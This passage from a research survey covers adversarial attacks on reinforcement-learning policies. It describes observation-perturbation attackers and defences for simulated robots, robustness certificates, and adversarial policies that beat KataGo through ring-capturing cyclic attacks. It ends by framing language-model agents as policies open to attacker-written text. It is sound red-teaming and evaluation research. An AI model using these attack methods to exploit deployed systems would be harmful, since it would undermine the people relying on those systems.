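| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

Robust Sarsa made the Ant and HalfCheetah robots almost stop, while SA-RL made them run backwards.

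SA-RL has to choose a value for every number in the observation, of which there are 17 in HalfCheetah and thousands in an Atari game. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD, which reduces the problem by splitting the attacker in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how to push the victim's action probabilities. An "actor", which needs no training, then uses the victim's gradient to find the perturbation that pushes them furthest in that direction. In an Atari game, the director chooses at most 18 numbers, one per action. In continuous tasks, it can choose a bad action, and the actor looks for a perturbation that brings the victim's action close to it. The director learns from the whole episode, so it can cause less damage now in order to cause more later.

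Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack pushes the policy as far as the limit allows in its chosen direction, so the search can ignore weaker pushes. An ideal director and actor would therefore find the worst case, but real ones only approximate it. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs the victim's weights.

In *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Wang (2022) objects that real attackers usually can't practise in the victim's training environment. Wang's attack needs only the policy, and perturbs each observation so that the policy favours actions it would normally be unlikely to take. This is equivalent to choosing the actions with the lowest expected return if the policy is optimal and its action probabilities depend on those returns in a particular way. The objection matters less for testing, because developers have the training environment and want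 to find the worst case.

### Smoothness, alternating training and worst-case values

Simply adding attacked observations to the training data often fails. When Zhang and colleagues did this in 2020 for half of the training steps in Hopper, the policy's ordinary return fell from about 3,168 to 174. They had more success with a penalty on abrupt changes in behaviour. They proved that the greatest loss of return under attack is at most

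2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max·D

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, ignoring its sign. D is the greatest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities, measured as the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, while the bound is about 19,800 times D. It is therefore uninformative once D exceeds about 0.005. The theorem gives a reason to keep D small but rarely a useful guarantee.

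During training, the penalty compares the policy's output at each state s with its output at the observation in B(s) that changes it most. An ordinary gradient search for that observation cannot start from s, because the difference there is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use convex relaxation, which calculates a range guaranteed to contain the network's output for every observation in B(s). In a humanoid task, training with the noisy search raised the return under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074 and the return without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624.

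The 2021 paper added alternating training, which works like the method of Pinto and colleagues but uses an SA-RL attacker instead of one that pushes the robot. Some policies also had a memory of earlier observations. Each entry in the table gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the strongest of six kinds of attack.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
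| Smoothness penalty | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Alternating | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| Alternating, memory and penalty | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Alternating training alone hardly helped Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers. The combination did best in both tasks, and its HalfCheetah policy kept most of its ordinary speed. That policy's lowest return under attack was 4,806, against robust Sarsa, while the SA-RL attackers only reduced its return to 5,058. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their attack because a trained network only approximates the best attacker.

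PA-AD can replace SA-RL in alternating training, but either way the developer has to train a second agent. WocaR-RL, a method published in 2022, trains an extra network to estimate worst-case values instead. In ordinary training, the estimated value of an action is the reward it earns plus the discounted value of what follows. WocaR-RL uses

reward + γ·(lowest value among the actions that an attacker could cause next)

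and finds those actions by convex relaxation. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values. Because the estimate carries forward from step to step, it can recognise a safe-looking move that leads towards danger, which the smoothness penalty can't do.

### Certificates for actions and for whole episodes

Convex relaxation can also prove that no permitted perturbation changes an action. For an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated return, the method bounds how far each alternative's estimated return could rise above that of the preferred action. If the bounds show that no alternative can overtake it, the action is certified. In Atari games with each pixel changed by at most 1/255, Zhang and colleagues certified every action taken in test episodes of Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

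If every action in an episode is certified, so is the return. The attacker can't change the first action, so the next true state is the same as without an attack, and the same holds for each later step. The Pong and Freeway proofs cover only the starting conditions tested.

A few uncertified actions break this chain, because the tester must then follow every alternative. With two possible actions at each of 50 uncertified steps, there are 2⁵⁰ possible episodes, more than a quadrillion. The RoadRunner agent scored about as well under attack as without one, so it may have been much more robust than its certificates could show.

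For a robot whose actions vary continuously, the program can bound how much each action changes. Bounding the return also requires bounding the robot's physical response, and small differences in a walking robot's movement can grow quickly.

Randomised smoothing offers a statistical guarantee for a whole episode without examining the network. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every observation after the attacker has altered it. Small perturbations are then hard to distinguish from the noise. If the noisy policy reaches a return of at least c with probability p when nobody attacks, then under attack it does so with probability at least

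Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and D is now the square root of the sum of the squared sizes of all perturbations in the episode. The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses each perturbation after seeing the episode so far.

Suppose a policy reaches the target return in 95% of unattacked episodes. An attacker whose total D equals σ cannot lower this below 74%. But an attacker who may add a perturbation of size 0.1σ at each of 1,000 steps has a D of about 3.2σ, and the guarantee falls to 6%. More noise would strengthen the guarantee for the same p, but it would make the task harder, so p might fall. The tester must also estimate p from a finite number of episodes and allow for the error.

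### 2,328 attackers against each agent

Certificates for long episodes are rarely tight, so most claims of robustness are still based on attacks. A learned attacker has its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes its network. If these settings are poor, the attacker may learn little, which makes the victim appear more robust than it is.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, measured how much the attacker's settings matter. They trained agents with six defences and attacked each one with PA-AD under 432 combinations of settings. For each defence they listed the strongest 5% of combinations, about 22, and found little overlap between the lists. A tester who tunes an attacker against one defence and reuses it on another will therefore often overestimate the second defence's robustness.

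In their main tests, each agent faced 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from robust Sarsa. They report that earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The 2,328 attackers come from three training runs for each of 776 combinations, so the increase in variety is smaller than it looks. The table gives each agent's return without an attack and against the most damaging attacker.

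| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Alternating, with SA-RL | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| Alternating, with PA-AD | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

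WocaR-RL had the highest return without an attack in HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but the lowest return under attack in all three tasks. In HalfCheetah, its return fell from 5,666 to −89 under attack, although its training had used an explicit estimate of its worst case.

Running many attackers of one type is not enough to establish that an agent is robust. In Walker2d, the agent trained in alternation with a PA-AD attacker scored 4,701 against the strongest of 600 SA-RL attackers but 1,624 against the strongest robust Sarsa attacker. The SA-RL result alone would have suggested that the agent kept about 80% of its ordinary return.

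Such tests require a lot of computation. Evaluating the six agents took about 8,292 processor-hours per task, although each policy had only two layers of 64 units. Andam and colleagues also tried batches of 7 to 56 randomly chosen settings for robust Sarsa. None of these batches found a stronger attack than the full search, but the larger ones came closer. A developer could use random settings for early checks and save the full search for agents that pass them.

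### Average, minimum and CVaR

Once there are hundreds of attackers, the tester has to combine their results into a score. The following example uses three agents and ten attackers.

| Agent | Worst attacker | Next worst | Each of the other eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| C | 800 | 2,800 | 3,000 |

Agent A has the highest mean (4,300) and median (5,000), but one attacker reduces its return to zero. Andam and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared five real agents. One that failed catastrophically against some attackers had a higher mean and median than one that never did.

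B ranks first by minimum return. C ranks first by conditional value at risk over the worst 20% of attackers, which here is the average of the two lowest returns, with 1,800, followed by A with 1,500 and B with 1,100. In Walker2d, the choice of fraction changed the ranking in practice. Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, did better than the smoothness penalty over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse over larger fractions.

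The minimum suits a threat model in which the attacker can try many settings and keep the best, while CVaR suits one in which the attacker might not find the best settings. However, CVaR depends on which attackers the tester includes. If the tester adds ten useless attackers that leave agent A's return at 5,000, the worst 20% contains four attackers instead of two, and A's CVaR rises from 1,500 to 3,250 although the agent is the same. Adding attackers can never raise the minimum. Pinto and colleagues used CVaR in robot training to improve results over a fraction of the situations a robot might meet, but a fraction of a list of attacker settings has no such natural meaning.

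Even the minimum score misses some failures, because the score against each attacker is an average. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attacker, discarded the best and worst quarters, and averaged the rest. If an attack makes a robot fall in 20% of episodes and leaves the others unchanged, the score excludes all the falls. Discarding these episodes makes results less sensitive to chance, but a safety test would also need to report them.

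### A defence tested by its own designers

Advis, the defence with the highest return under attack in all three tasks, is Andam and colleagues' own. It builds on Radial, which calculates the least favourable action probabilities that a perturbation could cause. Advis uses these as importance weights on episodes already collected to estimate the agent's return under attack, without new episodes or an extra network.

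The designers also reimplemented the five rival methods, partly because the existing code had faults. An error in the noisy search used for the smoothness penalty made the noise far too small early in training, so the search barely left its starting point. Later projects copied the error along with the code. The published code for WocaR-RL omitted a component, described in its paper, that gives more weight to states where a mistake would be especially harmful.

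Correcting the code makes the comparison more consistent, but the low scores then apply only to the new versions of these methods, trained under new conditions. Andam and colleagues trained every agent for 2 million steps. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used 5 million for alternating training in HalfCheetah and noted that training against an attacker usually takes longer. The 2021 agent scored 5,417 without an attack and 2,170 under the strongest one, while the 2026 version scored 5,401 and 343. The larger set of attackers may explain part of the difference, but so may the shorter training and a newer version of the simulator. Andam and colleagues also tested each defence separately, so they did not test the combination that did best in 2021.

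The way they chose the agents also favours high scores. For each method, they trained agents with many settings, discarded the weak ones, tested the rest against the full set of attackers and reported the agent that did best. They therefore used the same attackers to select the agent and to score it. All six methods had this advantage, which scoring the selected agents against held-out attackers would have removed.

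Advis's lead also varies. In HalfCheetah, Advis scores only 83 points higher than Radial, while both agents' returns varied by several hundred. In Hopper, its lead under attack is larger, but its return without an attack is the lowest of the six. The evidence that small sets of attackers are unreliable is stronger than the evidence for Advis, because it doesn't depend on which defence scores highest.

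### RoAd-RL and the limits of a common benchmark

A shared benchmark could remove some of these differences in code and training. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön released one in June 2026 with their paper *RoAd-RL*, which tests 192 configurations. Each combines one of six agents with one of three attacks or none, and one of seven defences or none. The agents used three learning algorithms on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. All the defences process the observation just before it reaches the policy, so the policy needs no retraining.

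The score is the agent's return averaged over a range of perturbation sizes, divided by its return without attack or defence. A score of 1 means no loss. The table gives some results under projected gradient descent, for agents trained with DQN or soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions.

| Agent | No defence | Average of last three observations | Rounding | Attack detector |
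| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lander, DQN | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.43 | −2.02 |
| Lander, SAC | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Motorway, SAC | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

On the lander, averaging recent observations recovered some of the loss, but the detector did far more harm than the attack. The detector replaces any observation it flags with the last one it accepted, so a false alarm leaves the agent acting on old information. On the motorway, the attack had no measurable effect on the SAC agent, so the defences caused the whole loss. Averaging would have looked safe if only the lander results had been reported.

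Some scores depend more on how robustness is measured than on how robust the agent is. The undefended PPO lander scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to a policy so weak that small perturbations sometimes improved its performance. The PPO motorway agent scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and defence reported. It may be robust, but an agent that ignores its observations would get the same score, as the coin-tossing policy does in the three rooms.

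The attacks are also weak compared with those in the other studies. None of them learns or plans over an episode, and none can adapt to the defence, because the software gives them access to the policy but not to the defence that will process their output. On the DQN lander, the single-step attack did more damage than projected gradient descent. For classifiers, such a result suggests that the projected gradient descent search is poor. By default, it takes ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted perturbation size, so it reaches the limit only if every step points the same way. For policies, another possible reason is that a perturbation that changes the next action more does not always reduce return more.

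A common benchmark can require everyone to use the same simulator, perturbation limits and tested code, and to report ordinary returns beside attacked ones, which would expose harmful defences. It can also publish every attacker's result so that readers can calculate whichever score fits their threat model. It can't supply a fixed list of attackers that is equally strong against every defence, because the strongest settings differ from one defence to the next, as Andam and colleagues found. The benchmark would instead have to standardise the search for attackers by specifying which types to train, over what range of settings and with how much computing time. It would then have to run that search afresh on each new agent, which would still give only a lower bound on the agent's vulnerability.

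## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and the attempts to repair them, since 2022

The simulated humanoids that Gleave and colleagues attacked in 2019 were clumsy by human standards, so their vulnerability might have been due to poor skill. Go offered a way to test this, because Go programs had been beating the best human players since 2016 and had trained through self-play against an opponent that was always trying to win. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises, with fewer cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. If skill removes the vulnerability, a very strong Go program should be hard to exploit.

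Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial policies against KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They published their first results in November 2022. The policies beat KataGo in almost every game but lost to human amateurs.

### KataGo and its search

David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and volunteers have since donated computing time to train it further by self-play. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The network also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game, which speeds up learning.

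KataGo uses this network to look ahead, by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimates for every earlier position on the line. Each repetition is called a visit. In the standard version of the method, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

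Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result estimated for the move so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, n(a) is the number of visits it has received, N is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

KataGo gets stronger with more search, which is measured in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they attacked played like a top-100 European player without search, and that with 4,096 visits per move it played much better than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

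### An attacker trained against a frozen KataGo

The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it had grey-box access, which here meant it could run any position through KataGo's network and see the output, but could not read the weights.

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's own training method. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it sampled KataGo's replies from the move probabilities of KataGo's network.

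The simpler version treats KataGo as though it played without searching. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search for every simulated reply. With 4,096 visits, each reply would take 4,096 evaluations instead of one, so the researchers used the simpler version for most of their experiments.

An attacker that starts with random moves loses almost every game against KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. The same problem may have stopped approximate best response in chess. Wang and colleagues addressed it with a curriculum. The attacker first played an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it was beating the latest network, it faced that network with more and more visits, up to 131,072. The attacker also predicted who would own each point, which let it learn something from the games it lost.

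### The passing attack

The first successful attacker secured one corner of the board and scattered stones across the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the computer scoring rules in use, a player receives no points for an empty area that also borders the opponent's stones, so KataGo lost most of its territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

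Go players objected that the attack exploited a technicality, since KataGo would have won easily under human scoring, as AlphaZero would have in Timbers and colleagues' games. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules, and passing was a mistake under those rules.

The attack was also fragile. When KataGo used 8 visits, the attacker won 88% of games with its exact search but only 15% with its less compute-intensive one. Wang and colleagues then blocked the attack with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves are inside territory it cannot lose. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the amended program, which was nearly as strong as the original in ordinary play. The researchers added the rule to stop new attackers from learning the same trick, according to *Pass attack*, a page on their website. They then trained another attacker from scratch,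 and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A large group in open space is usually safe because it has many such points or can make permanent ones.

The new attacker starts by placing a few stones in an area where KataGo is stronger. These stones look doomed, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside, so the ring starts to run out of adjacent empty points. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which would open up space, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last point and captures the whole ring. The loss is usually large enough to decide the game.

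Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, analysed one such game in *Game analysis*. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% by the ninth move, and Pelrine judged that a person would easily have seen and avoided the trap. In most games that KataGo lost, its estimate stayed above 99% until late in the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The table gives the results against KataGo without the rule about passing. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

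| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The 72% comes from only 50 games, so its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helped KataGo, but even an impractical amount did not protect it. Giving the attacker more than 600 visits did not help it win more often, so it was not winning by calculating further ahead.

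Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A more efficient training method might have produced a better Go player with that much computation, so Wang and colleagues also looked for evidence that the attacker had found a specific weakness. They found a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and human amateurs beat the attacker. The team ran the attacker on a public Go server for a month, and even novices won against it.

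### Other programs and human imitators

The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs trained by self-play, although it had never played them and its search still assumed that they would reply like KataGo. These figures look small, but ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. On the Elo scale for rating players, someone d points weaker than an opponent should win a share of games equal to

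1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

which is 3.5% when d is about 576. A player that far below the world's best human would still be a strong professional. A program that loses to amateurs should practically never win against ELF OpenGo, so even 3.5% is evidence of a shared flaw.

Wu tested several of these programs by hand and found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged positions with rings. The attacker's low win rates against the other programs are probably due more to how closely it had adapted to KataGo than to those programs being safer.

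Pelrine then learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Under normal conditions on a public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that had no connection with the team. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Other people have used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. People can exploit the weakness without the millions of training steps and the access to KataGo's network that it took to find it.

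Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo and studied its evaluations since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Years of ordinary use by experts had therefore not tested the program adequately.

### Whether KataGo is superhuman

These defeats started an argument about whether Go programs should be called "superhuman". According to the title of a 2023 forum post, there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players beat the strongest ones. Wang and colleagues kept the word because KataGo far outplays every human in ordinary games. The two sides are partly describing different things, average performance against ordinary opponents and performance in the worst case.

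In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) defined the worst-case standard more precisely. They call a program human-robust if even its worst play meets the standard of ordinary human judgement. Their test supposes an observer who knows everything and can hand the game to a person of ordinary skill at any moment. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. KataGo fails even when the person is an amateur, because an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring.

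They also define training-compute robustness as the least computing power needed to train an attacker that beats the program in a given share of games while using no more computing power per move than the program does. A successful attack sets only an upper limit on this figure, because another attack may need less training. A copy of the program wins half its games against the original, so the figure for a 50% win rate can never exceed the computing power used to train the program. If the attacker can read the program's weights, it can copy them without any training, and the figure falls to zero.

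Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each program improved against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. None of the repaired programs in their study improved that quickly against its strongest attacker.

A match in July 2026 raised the separate question of how far KataGo is ahead of people in ordinary play. South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. *Go Lives* (Lantz, 2026) describes the handicap as a slight advantage, worth roughly one extra move at the start. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026), it put Shin about 17 points ahead. Shin had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

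Shin lost the first game badly, then won by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes the wins to a strategy of securing territory and avoiding fights. This strategy is unlike the cyclic attack, so the match provides no evidence about KataGo's vulnerability to that attack. The results suggest that KataGo's lead over the best human, at 20 seconds per move, is worth roughly two stones, but they do not suggest that Shin would win on even terms.

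### KataGo's training on attack positions

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo to resist cyclic attacks. KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where such an attack was already under way, and left the rest of the training unchanged to preserve its strength in ordinary games. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more versions of the attack.

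By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Even without search, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the researchers' web page *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for a further 1,155 processor-days against repaired versions of KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings.

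Tseng and colleagues attacked a version from December 2023, which had trained on attack positions for a year. They started one attacker from an early stage of the original attacker's training, before it had learned to build rings, hoping it would learn a different attack. It did, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

In a new exploit called the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the attacker has arranged the board so that doing so would recreate an earlier position, which the rules of Go forbid. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason, so it had the information it needed. The attack became much less effective as KataGo's visits increased.

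Another attacker, whose training continued from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version, still used rings. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both of these attackers to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against a version of KataGo from May 2024, which had been trained on attack positions for about 17 months. Training the attacker took 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo up to that point, or 9% including the earlier training that the attacker inherited. The attacker used a version of the same attack, with larger, longer rings, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

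### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developers had prioritized ordinary playing strength and used very few attack positions. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough repair by training the 2022 network against the original attacker, then training the attacker against the repaired network, and repeating the cycle nine times. In each round of repair, the network played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

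In each round, the network soon learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games with 256 visits, though rarely all of them. It also kept beating attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games from those rounds.

Tseng and colleagues trained the last attacker in this series against the final network. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. To check that the result did not depend on the series, they trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate networks and, like the gift attacker, started from a version that had not yet learned to build rings. It still learned to build them. Trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

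The attacker from the main series won 59% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, so the separate attacker's low score at that setting does not show that the network was nearly safe. A third attacker, like the separate one, did well at 512 visits and poorly at 4,096, winning 91% and 5% of games. Neither the separate attacker nor the third had trained against more than 512 visits, which may partly explain their low scores at 4,096.

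The repair also made the network worse at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the unrepaired 2022 network won 66% of games against the final repaired network.

Nine rounds of training may have been too few to make the network robust. Training the attackers took 5,114 processor-days, compared with 282 for the defences. To save computing power, the researchers ended several later rounds before the attacker could win at high visit counts, so the network sometimes trained against weak opponents. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust, but that researchers would first need a way to find attacks with much less computing power.

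### Local patterns and transformers

Wu suggested that the type of network might be the cause. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. Such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail on large groups. For example, if each stone's safety depends on support passed along from its neighbours, support that passes all the way round a ring of stones could be counted twice. KataGo's network also has parts that summarise the whole board, but these may not represent the shape of an individual group.

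Go programs already had a known weakness of this kind. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones in a zigzag across the board, and the outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but the developers of ELF OpenGo reported in 2019 that their program struggled with them. People already knew about ladders, so they could write a fix by hand. KataGo's network receives a hand-written input that marks stones a ladder can capture.

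A transformer, by contrast, lets every point on the board use information directly from every other point. If convolution caused the weakness, a program built on a transformer should not have it. Wu said beforehand that such a program might or might not have the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play. *Vision transformer*, a page on their website, puts its strength just below superhuman at 32,768 visits.

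The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again using rings. This further training took about 409 processor-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer itself. The attack shows that a program can have the weakness without a convolutional network.

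In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. They compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. They used 24 positions from the original attacker's games with KataGo, each with a ring already on the board, and the attacker played each position 30 times. The attacker won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network also predicted the outcome of ladders more accurately (80.01% compared with 59.15%).

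Combining information from across the board therefore seems to help. It is unclear how much it helps against an attacker that adapts, because Ju and colleagues did not retrain theirs. Against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, retraining raised the attacker's win rate from 2.5% to 78%, even though the transformer was searching 128 times as much. The 720 games in the ResTNet test also came from only 24 positions, so the result is less certain than it would be if each game had come from a different position.

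The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving its self-play to transformers in August. The new networks are stronger in ordinary play, but Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that switching networks will be enough to stop cyclic attacks.

### Self-play and limited search

After convolution was ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suggested self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. The other programs with this weakness share both convolution and self-play with KataGo, but the transformer shares only self-play with them.

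Ju and colleagues' experiment complicates this explanation. They trained their networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional network still lost 70% of its games from positions with rings. Large rings under attack are probably very rare in both self-play and human games.

A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation either, because the network in the nine-round experiment played many games against attackers that built rings, and each new variation still defeated it. The variations differed in details such as the size and position of the group inside the ring. The same defence works against all of them, so a person who learns to stop one can stop the rest. The repaired networks seem to have learned many separate cases without learning the general principle.

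Limited search may explain why looking ahead does not correct the network's mistake. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the team's announcement of the repair experiments, had blamed convolution but conceded that the transformer result counted against this. The commenter suggested instead that the attacks delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to predict.

The search formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the network gives the move that would save the ring a probability of 0.0001, and c is 1. After 4,096 visits to other moves, the untried move has a bonus of 0.0001 × 64, or 0.0064, which is too small to matter if the other moves seem even slightly better. After ten million visits, the bonus is about 0.32, and the search will probably try the move. But the move may still look no better than the rest, because the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe in every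 line that ends before the capture.

This fits the results, since more search helped in every experiment but did not eliminate the weakness. The original mistake still comes from the network. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so the ring was complete in one and open in the other. Activity in KataGo's network was similar for both up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Training KataGo on attack positions had changed the same parts. Researchers might explain the error directly if they could work out what those parts compute.

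### What retraining did to the old attackers

Each time the developers retrained a KataGo network on positions from an attacker's games, that attacker lost most of its value as a test. The table gives each attacker's win rate before and after this training. Within each row, KataGo used the same number of visits.

| Attacker | KataGo's visits | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original cyclic attacker | No search | 100% | 5.9% |
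| Cyclic attacker of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
| Gift attacker | 512 | 91% | 0% |

KataGo would have seemed almost fully repaired in 2023 and again in 2024 if it had been tested only against these attackers. Each time, a newly trained attacker won far more often than they did. KataGo also learned to resist the second group of attacks faster than the first, so the attackers that used them became outdated sooner.

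Tests with new attackers revealed much more about old networks. In the nine-round experiment, attackers could generally beat the networks from all earlier rounds, even though they lost to the next round's network. The December 2023 version of KataGo also proved weaker than its first test had shown. The attacker trained against it had won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, but the attacker trained against the May 2024 version won 35% against the same December network at the same number of visits.

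Testers can still use an old attacker to check whether later training has undone a repair, but to find the remaining weaknesses they have to train a new attacker against the current network. It is better to train several from different starting points, because their results can differ widely, as with the scores of 4% and 59% against one network.

The KataGo project continuously rates its networks, in more than two million games so far, but only against each other. It warns that this may slightly inflate the ratings. It varies their opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors distortions, but a network that has never trained to exploit another is unlikely to build rings on purpose. The higher ratings of the 2026 transformers are therefore good evidence that they play ordinary Go better, but almost no evidence about whether a new attacker could beat them.

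## Attacks on language-model agents and robot-control models, 2023 to 2026

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model decide what to do next, for example while it sorts email, repairs software or books a trip. The model is a policy in the same sense as a Go network or a robot controller. Its observation x is all the text it has received so far: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of every tool it has used. Its action a is a piece of text that the surrounding program carries out, such as a command to send a message or open a web page. The model writes this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an action is

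π(a | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens. The state is the real mailbox, code or bank account, which the model knows only through what its tools return. An episode is one task.

Strangers write much of what a language-model agent reads. A Go program's opponent can change the board only by playing legal moves, but anyone who knows an email agent's address can send it whatever text they choose.

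### Indirect prompt injection

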